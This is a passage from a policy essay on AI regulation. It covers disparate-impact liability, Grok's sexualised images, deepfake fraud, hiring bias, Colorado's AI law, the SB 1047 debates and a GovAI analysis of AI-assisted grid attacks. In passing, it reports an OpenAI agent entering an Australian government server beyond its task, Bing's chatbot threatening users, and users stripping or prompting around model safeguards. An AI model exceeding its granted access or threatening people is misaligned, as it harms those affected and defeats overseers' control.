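Courts can examine a discrimination claim in ways they cannot examine a forecast. A rejected applicant can sue, demand records, and have a statistician compare the software's decisions across groups. Under the American doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that disadvantages a protected group much more than others can be unlawful if it lacks adequate justification, even if nobody intended the disparity.

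In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations and its allies urged Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law for developers and users of AI. The Trump administration is trying to end that form of liability. The coalition warned that without it, victims would have to show deliberate discrimination, which is "nearly impossible to prove" against software. It also asked for independent bias audits and a right for individuals to sue. When the Senate Commerce Committee considered several technology bills in August, the coalition objected that guardrails without civil-rights protections "are not meaningful guardrails". The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) cites its own poll, in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that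 AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. That is strong support for one rule, but it doesn't show whether the same people consider discrimination a higher priority than preventing a biological attack.

Litigation also addresses only some of the harm. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* page, which promotes a federal bill of that name, points out that people often don't know an algorithm harmed them "until it's too late". An applicant who receives a form rejection can't tell whether a person read the application.

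### The power to choose which risks count

The most distrustful argument questions AI executives' motives for warning of catastrophe. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decisions, compares them with the tobacco executives of 1953, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future dangers, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control their inventions. He notes that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, and that none of the executives then paused.

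The timing is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no document showing such a plan. He thinks executives are more likely to have seen the story's power and used it than to have conspired. The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit his account well either, since Meta and Google opposed the bill that most seriously addressed catastrophe.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that stories about all-powerful AI have "narrowed the scope for policy intervention" to a quarrel over whether to speed up or slow down. It says these stories also make technical specialists the default experts on hospitals and schools, ahead of nurses and parents. This could be true even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere, but whether such warnings have drawn attention away from present harms would have to be measured.

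### Sexual images of women and children

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok produced the pictures and posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

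Those totals are extrapolations, and the larger one depends on a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear. The New York Times used a more conservative method and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The campaign group didn't examine users' requests, so its figure doesn't separate photographs of real people altered without consent from pictures of people who don't exist. Its estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample. But even if only a small share of the 3 million images showed real women, the victims would number in the thousands. xAI restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and, under pressure from several governments, announced days later that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

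The firmest numbers come from organisations that review each item individually. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. They placed about two-thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The yearly totals are minimums, because the analysts count only what they find.

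The American figure is much larger. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US tip line, received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from about 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train its models. Those reports don't measure how much abuse material people made with AI.

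Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything. UNICEF and its partners estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. That figure depends on children's answers, scaled up to whole populations. Adult victims are even harder to count, because the tip lines exist for children and a woman may never learn that someone has made such a picture of her.

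The main federal law on the subject is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or "digital forgeries". The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

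The Act has gaps that the Grok episode exposed. It covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini will usually fall outside it. It punishes publication, and a man who makes an explicit image and keeps it on his own computer has not published anything. Nor does it require a developer to test whether its model will produce such images. (Other federal laws already prohibit sexual images of children, including realistic computer-made ones.)

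### Cloned voices and faces

Fraud is the easiest of these harms to measure in money. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the finance director and other colleagues were all deepfakes. Simpler scams use a few seconds of recorded speech to imitate a relative's voice and ask for cash urgently.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first published separate figures for AI in its report for 2025. It counted more than 22,000 complaints with some connection to AI and about $893 million in losses, around 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total reported losses. The category covers more than cloned voices and faces. It is also incomplete, because many victims don't report fraud, and people deceived by a good imitation may never realise that AI was involved. Some of these losses would have happened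 without AI, since criminals impersonated relatives and company directors by phone and email long before they had it. The FBI's total doesn't separate out the losses that AI added.

The Take It Down Act doesn't cover phone scams that use AI-generated voices, but ordinary fraud law does, whatever tool the criminal uses. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission also ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. Police have more trouble tracking down the callers, who are often abroad, than identifying a law they have broken.

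### Rejected by software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software, which could make a software supplier directly liable.

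In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. She did not rule that anyone had suffered discrimination. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period the claim covers. One biased product could therefore affect a very large number of applications, but the figure includes applicants of every age and people who weren't qualified for the job.

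Experiments can isolate the effect of an applicant's name, which is hard to do in a lawsuit over real applicants. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues published such an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They assembled about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, randomly assigned names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked five language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to score them. Because the names were assigned regardless of qualifications, any systematic gap in scores had to come from the name.

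The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than white men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a fixed score, the gaps would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points. That effect is small for one application but considerable over a long job search, particularly if many employers use the same model.

It is less clear that software is worse than the people it replaces. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. That is about the size of the effect An and Huang's team found, though the comparison is loose because Kline's team measured real replies and An and Huang's team simulated a cut-off. Results also vary with the tool.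 In a 2024 experiment at the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested a different type of language model and found that it usually favoured men's names. Newer models may behave differently again.

There is no official figure for how many Americans have lost a job or a home to biased software, and companies have little reason to produce one. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. When researchers checked 391 of the city's employers, they found audits from 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the other 373 may have broken it or concluded that it didn't apply to them.

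### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. The Colorado AI Act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess its effects, manage the risk of discrimination and report cases to the state's attorney general. Business groups objected, and legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), SB 26-189 repealed and replaced the act on May 14, before it took effect.

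Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and focuses more on what happens to the individual. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. For example, a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan will have to disclose this, show the customer the data behind the refusal and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). Within 30 days, the bank must send the customer an explanation that includes how to request "meaningful human review".

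Enforcement is much weaker than the civil-rights coalition wants. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to correct a violation unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. People can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the software's developer and user would then share liability according to fault.

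The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, but the threshold for that is still undecided, and the attorney general's draft rules offered both a low and a high one. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for changes and more time. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's case, but that case challenged the repealed Act, and in early December there is nothing yet to enforce. Documenting a harm thoroughly has evidently not been enough to bring a strong law against it into force.

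### A real harm may not be the largest

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the House Democrats within days in *Setting the Record Straight*. He conceded that SB 1047 did nothing about deepfakes and agreed that they need regulation. But he called the choice between present and future harms a "false dichotomy" and pointed out that his organisation campaigned on both.

Supporters of catastrophic-risk laws also reply that documentation establishes that a harm is real, but not that it is the largest harm or the one a new law could do most to reduce. Dealing with documented harms first would put any unprecedented disaster last, however likely or large, because nobody can document an event before it happens. Deepfakes themselves show that waiting for documentation leaves people to be harmed in the meantime. Reddit users were circulating fake pornography of actresses by late 2017, but Congress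 passed the Take It Down Act more than seven years later, after legislators were persuaded by a record of people who had already been victims.

Lofgren's side has a good answer to this, based on the expected-loss test that advocates of early regulation use themselves. Nobody needs to guess the probability of a harm that happens every day. If a law prevented a tenth of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, it would save about $89 million a year, nearly as much as lowering the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Officials could check the first saving against next year's complaints, but they might never know whether they had achieved the second. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to the women and children in Grok's pictures.

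The comparison gives the opposite result if the possible disaster is ten times larger or the law ten times more effective against it. Someone who wants to put documented harms first therefore has to claim either that catastrophes are very unlikely or that laws would do little to prevent them. Lofgren and Eshoo came close to claiming both. They saw no sound evidence for the bill's core provisions and expected it to have "minimal effect" on people trying to build weapons.

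## The case for regulating uses and strengthening defences instead of models

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he took the dangers it addressed seriously. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill singled out the builders of the largest models. Many other opponents share that objection but agree on little else. Some would regulate what people do with AI, some would strengthen the likely targets, and some mainly want American developers to stay ahead of China.

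### Rules that follow the use

Newsom objected to a threshold based on size and cost because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model doing trivial jobs would have faced strict rules. He wanted legislation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". According to Fortune (2024), he proposed a task force led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to devise new guardrails, and wanted a future bill to cover only AI deployed in high-risk environments.

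A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses computing power to determine which models it covers but imposes much lighter duties. This suggests that the burden on developers had mattered to him at least as much as the computing threshold.

Rules on uses work best when the user is easy to find and wants to obey the law. A regulator can inspect a utility that lets AI software operate its breakers, and can require a person to approve each command. That would prevent some accidents that SB 53 does not cover, because it binds only developers. But someone trying to make nerve gas will not seek a regulator's approval and is already committing a serious crime, so a further rule about AI use would add little except a longer prison sentence.

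General-purpose models are also hard to regulate for agencies that each cover one sector. Wang, Selbst, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators spent years applying sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit and housing. Wang and colleagues expect enforcement against generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to need new tools whether or not it needs new laws.

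### The maker of the motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made the best-known argument for regulating uses in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, his mid-2024 letter about an earlier version of SB 1047. The same electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, Ng argued, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines. Regulators can instead check finished blenders for safety and ban some kinds of munitions.

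Ng's technical reason for treating AI models the same way was that nobody knows how to build one that people cannot adapt to harmful uses. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safety rules, and users regularly get around the rules of closed models through prompting. A developer therefore cannot guarantee that nobody will use its model to cause $500 million in damage, and Ng feared that the bill might make developers liable if somebody did.

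Li (2024) shared that fear in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, a Fortune commentary. She also warned that the shutdown requirement would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker could switch off. She expected university researchers and students, who depend on open models, to suffer most. She wanted a "moonshot mentality" towards public investment in AI education and research, and rules that support open development. Her own company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, which gave her a commercial interest in the outcome but doesn't make her argument wrong.

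The bill was narrower than Li described. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers had to take only "reasonable safeguards" and that the shutdown rule, as he read it, did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to amendments that limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer". But Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought that the changes had reduced the harm to open-source developers without removing it, and that companies the size of Google could set up compliance systems far more easily than start-ups could.

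Ng's comparison has two weaknesses. First, governments do restrict general-purpose supplies when one misuse is bad enough. American pharmacies, for example, have kept cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter since 2006 because people make methamphetamine from that ingredient. Second, the comparison depends on a person supplying the harmful purpose. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government server in June 2026 had a harmless task, and an inspector examining that application in advance would have found nothing alarming. Regulating applications is therefore a better answer to misuse than to loss of control.

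### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed this alternative most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform society, but only over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. They consider catastrophic misuse a real possibility and think the main defences against it have to be outside the model.

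Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The criminal might use AI to read a target's social media posts, pick out personal details and write a persuasive message. Each step is harmless on its own, and a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. A developer can make the model refuse all such requests, which blocks honest users, or allow them, which helps criminals. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

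Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to larger attacks. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so they want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. To defend against hackers, they want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report software flaws. They call this resilience, meaning a target's ability to resist and recover from an attack or failure. The argument about biology weakens if models can supply much of the practical skill, and only experiments can show whether they can.

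Resilience has an advantage in the expected-loss test because it also protects against dangers unrelated to AI. Suppose that better equipment cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout from an AI-assisted attack by 0.1 percentage points, and the chance of one from storms or ordinary hackers by another 0.2 points. The equipment would be worth $300 million a year, while a rule on models that was equally effective against AI-assisted attacks would be worth $100 million.

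The two researchers oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on publishing weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher controls to keep AI scarce. Also, if everyone had to rely on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all their customers at once, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But the researchers support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so their position is compatible with most of SB 53.

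They also expected companies to catch dangerous systems early out of ordinary commercial caution. They wrote that a robot that was told to fetch paperclips quickly and resorted to theft would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". The Australian case closely resembles that example, but OpenAI was slow to notice it. The case also supports their main recommendation, since a properly secured server would have kept the agent out regardless of why it tried to get in.

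The journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Thompson thought its dangers could justify "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out three features that make a measure extraordinary: it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

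Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time. Since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, they argued, governments should spend those months improving defences. Restricting access and improving defences can work together. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic withheld a model with exceptional hacking ability from the public but gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor called such efforts important but insufficient.

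They argue that governments neglect resilience because legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate and many organisations have to do the work. This is also the most serious practical objection to relying on resilience, since defences protect nobody if Congress never funds them. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities but only a handful of frontier developers, and a president can restrict those developers with a single order.

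### Innovation and the race with China

Other opponents object mainly to the cost of rules, which amounts to claiming that *C*, the yearly cost of a rule in the expected-loss test, is much larger than its supporters admit. One reason, given in an essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, is that inventions build on earlier ones, so slowing progress now also slows it later. The essay also argues that laws passed as experiments tend to become permanent, though Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect.

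The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long been sceptical of warnings about AI catastrophe. In ITIF's 2023 *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar compared them to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She didn't dismiss the risk altogether, and proposed an institute to detect artificial general intelligence and prepare a response. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists could answer the black-hole fear by pointing to cosmic rays, which had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, and nobody has a similar natural experiment for AI.

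By 2026 ITIF was concentrating on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson wrote that Congress had made a mistake the year before by dropping a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But ITIF's Center for Data Innovation now accepts some federal rules on models. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) welcomed a bipartisan draft bill with transparency requirements for the most powerful systems and independent audits by licensed verifiers. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, so ITIF's remaining dispute with supporters of such laws is partly about whether Congress or the states should write them.

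R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warns that a few states could in effect set national standards and put the country at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The patchwork is small for catastrophic risk, because New York copied California's definitions. It is a much bigger problem for the laws on particular uses that Ng and Newsom prefer, such as those on hiring, lending and deepfakes, which vary by sector as well as by state.

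The argument about China holds only if a rule would slow American developers significantly. Mandatory approval before each release might do that, but a duty to publish a safety plan is unlikely to change which country leads.

### What the Trump administration opposes

President Trump's tone on AI risk changed in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

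News outlets disagree about one word in that speech. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would rule out strong American laws. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which would limit his objection to international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fits the second version, and contrasts Trump with China's president, Xi Jinping, who wanted the technology to remain under human control. In both versions, Trump also refuses to allow "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence, so even the second gives little encouragement to domestic regulation.

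The administration wants Congress to pass a national framework. Longe (2026), in *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, lists the seven subjects of the version the administration published in March, including child protection, free speech, innovation and preemption. Catastrophic risk does not appear in any of the seven headings. The administration is willing to be strict abroad, and in November it moved to require licences before data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries could supply advanced American chips to Chinese customers.

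The Trump administration has been less consistent at home. A June 2026 order, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", called for voluntary government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The administration opposes regulation, yet it had used executive power to restrict specific models, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against a few weeks earlier.

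### How much evidence is enough

Newsom, Lofgren and many researchers wanted rules that rest on observed risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed that new rules wait until policymakers understand AI's "marginal risks" compared with existing computer systems. Marginal risk is the same idea as uplift. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Li, Narayanan and 14 colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, but they did not ask governments to do nothing in the meantime.

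Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of proof can stop governments from ever getting the proof. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to study than others. A good record can mislead too, as the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

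Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, such as releasing it, from *process* regulation, which governs how they work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Even when ignorance is a reason to postpone a ban, they argue, governments should require reporting at once, because the reports would reduce that ignorance. Of the 15 process measures they list, they found that the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI. On this view, governments can use a computing threshold to decide who must register, even though it measures danger poorly, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

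That underestimates the cost of some items on their list. Independent risk assessments take money and skilled staff, which a start-up may not have. Another item would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could expose a company to large damages. Casper and colleagues want that pressure because it would push developers towards the best practice in the industry, but it also means the rule would do more than gather information.

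They also compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco companies, and they criticise Bommasani's group because five of its 17 members had not disclosed industry affiliations. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is mistaken. A better reason for suspicion is that people can easily use the same demand against any law. Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser whom they quote, used it to dismiss rules on AI discrimination, a harm Lofgren said had "ample evidence".

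The two camps disagree less about the next step than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants transparency laws first and binding rules once the evidence supports them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls that sequence "ostensibly sensible" but doubts that it matches the civilisational dangers Amodei describes. The sequence also leaves open which finding would justify a binding rule. A legislature could set that threshold in advance, for example by making safeguards compulsory once independent tests show that a model gives novices a specified amount of help with a nerve agent.

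## Could AI help bring down a power grid?

AI models can already do much of the work of breaking into a company's computers, and in tests they have made industrial equipment move. Causing a blackout on the scale of a national disaster would take far more. The fullest public analysis is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It found that the main obstacle to such a blackout is coordinating many attacks at once. Smaller attacks look considerably easier, and California's legal threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that some of them might cross it.

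### How a grid stays in balance, and how it fails

Grids store only a little of the electricity they carry, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Engineers track the balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when there is too much supply. To keep the frequency steady, operators forecast demand, schedule power stations to meet it and hold others in reserve. AI already helps with forecasting. According to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, it can relate demand to weather, holidays and people's habits in more detail than older methods, even for individual buildings.

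Automatic devices called relays protect the equipment. If the current, voltage or frequency leaves the safe range, a relay opens a circuit breaker, a switch that disconnects the line or generator before it burns out. This normally contains a fault, but on a heavily loaded grid it can also spread one, because the lost line's power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If those overload, their relays disconnect them too. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

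On August 14, 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so operators did not realize how serious the situation was. Once the failures began to cascade, they cut off power to roughly 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario within about seven minutes. Most of the equipment survived this accidental blackout because breakers opened in time, and most customers had power again within two days. The grid would probably recover about as quickly from an attack that only set off a cascade.

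### From the office to the control room

Utilities use ordinary office computers for email, billing and staff records, and operational technology (OT) to control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and breakers. A hacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password normally gets into the office computers, and a well-run utility puts barriers between those and its OT. A hacker who gets past the barriers faces specialised equipment, often decades old, that varies from one substation to the next. The hacker then has to work out which device controls what and how the rest of the grid will respond. Engineers can also drive to many substations and operate the breakers by hand.

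In December 2015, a Russian military unit cut power to parts of Ukraine. The hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies, then took over the operators' controls and opened breakers at dozens of substations. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that more than 200,000 people lost power for several hours. American investigators counted about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within one to six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers manually.

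A year later, Russian hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour with software written for grid equipment. The software was also meant to disable protective relays, which could have allowed equipment to be damaged when crews reconnected it, but that part failed because of programming mistakes. So even a well-funded state team, attacking a country it had studied for years, caused only two short blackouts.

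Hackers sometimes cause disruption without reaching the controls. In May 2021 criminals infected the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the US East Coast's fuel. The company shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

GovAI's researchers estimated that for a blackout to cause $100 billion in losses, around 100 million people, more than a quarter of the US population, would have to go without electricity for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

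The Ukrainian figures support this. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours comes to 16.8 billion person-hours. In 2015, 225,000 customers lost power for at most six hours each, which makes at most 1.35 million customer-hours, smaller by a factor of about 12,400. But a customer is a household or a business, and if each represents two and a half people, the factor falls to about 5,000. Many of those customers got power back well before six hours had passed, which raises the factor again, so 10,000 is a reasonable round estimate.

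GovAI examined two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, such as large transformers, which often take more than a year to replace. Or they could set off a cascade of failures and then defeat every attempt to restart the grid for a week, while engineers who now know about the attack disconnect suspect computers and switch to manual control. The researchers found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route. Attackers are limited by their capacity to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

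An attack on Poland in December 2025 shows that hackers can break into many energy sites without causing a blackout. They got into more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heating plant, and wrecked some of the control equipment. The wind and solar farms kept generating, and nobody lost power.

AI developers typically promise extra safeguards once a model shows a particular dangerous ability. GovAI's finding complicates that approach because no single ability would make the $100 billion attack possible, which leaves no obvious test for it. The researchers concluded that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for it alone. They thought attacks causing $10 billion in damage were qualitatively easier and might provide more useful thresholds.

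### What a blackout costs in money and lives

A loss of $100 billion spread over 700 million person-days is about $143 per person per day. At that rate, the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 corresponds to roughly 7 million person-days without power, such as a million people losing power for a week.

The 2003 blackout allows a rough check of GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day. The blackout affected about 40 million people in the United States, so one day would come to $5.7 billion at that rate. The official investigation put American losses between $4 billion and $10 billion, or about $7 billion to $18 billion in today's money. GovAI's rate may therefore be somewhat low for a short blackout, but it is not wildly wrong.

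Costs may not rise in proportion to an outage's length or size, though. A factory loses whatever it was making as soon as the power fails, which makes short outages expensive for their length. Other costs appear only after days, when hospital generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop. Size matters too, because repair crews from neighbouring states can help a city but not a third of the country. However, people postpone some purchases rather than abandon them, so part of the lost trade comes back.

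Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, left people without electricity for months and did about $90 billion in damage, or 87% of the island's annual output. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies that percentage to the whole United States and reaches a figure above $20 trillion. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Maria also destroyed homes, roads and ports, which a cyberattack would mostly leave standing, so it is better evidence of how long a wrecked grid takes to repair than of what lost electricity costs.

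A much-quoted 2015 scenario falls between these figures. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined hackers damaging generators in the north-eastern United States and blacking out 15 states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reported that 93 million people would lose power and the economy would lose $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion of that.

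The lower Lloyd's loss estimate is more than twice GovAI's, although slightly fewer people lose power. Some areas in the Lloyd's scenario have no power for weeks, and the estimate includes losses from supply-chain disruption far from the blackout. Both scenarios assume a successful attack, so they estimate how large the loss would be but provide no evidence that it is likely.

Blackouts also kill people, mostly out of public view. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell found about 90 more deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout than would normally be expected. Only a few were obvious accidents such as carbon monoxide poisoning. Most came from heart disease, lung disease and other ordinary causes, which heat, climbing stairs and failed medical equipment can make worse.

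New York had about 8 million people and was without power for up to 29 hours. If deaths rose in proportion to person-days without power, GovAI's scenario would kill around 6,500 people, and a blackout of about 5 million person-days would kill more than 50. These are crude extrapolations from one hot August night, and a week without power would probably be deadlier per day. They suggest that a blackout would reach SB 53's casualty and financial thresholds at about the same size. Prosecutors might still struggle to use the casualty threshold, because excess deaths are estimated statistically and nobody can say which of the victims would otherwise have lived.

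| Blackout | Who lost power | For how long | Estimated loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI scenario | About 100 million people | About a week | $100 billion | Hypothetical attack |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million people | Up to several weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Hypothetical attack |
| North America, 2003 | About 50 million people | Hours to four days | $4–10 billion (US only, 2003 prices) | Accident |
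| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | No reliable figure | Attack |

### Who would attack, and who could

The states best able to attack a grid have strong reasons not to. GovAI's researchers thought that top-tier states might already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that the prospect of retaliation deters them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

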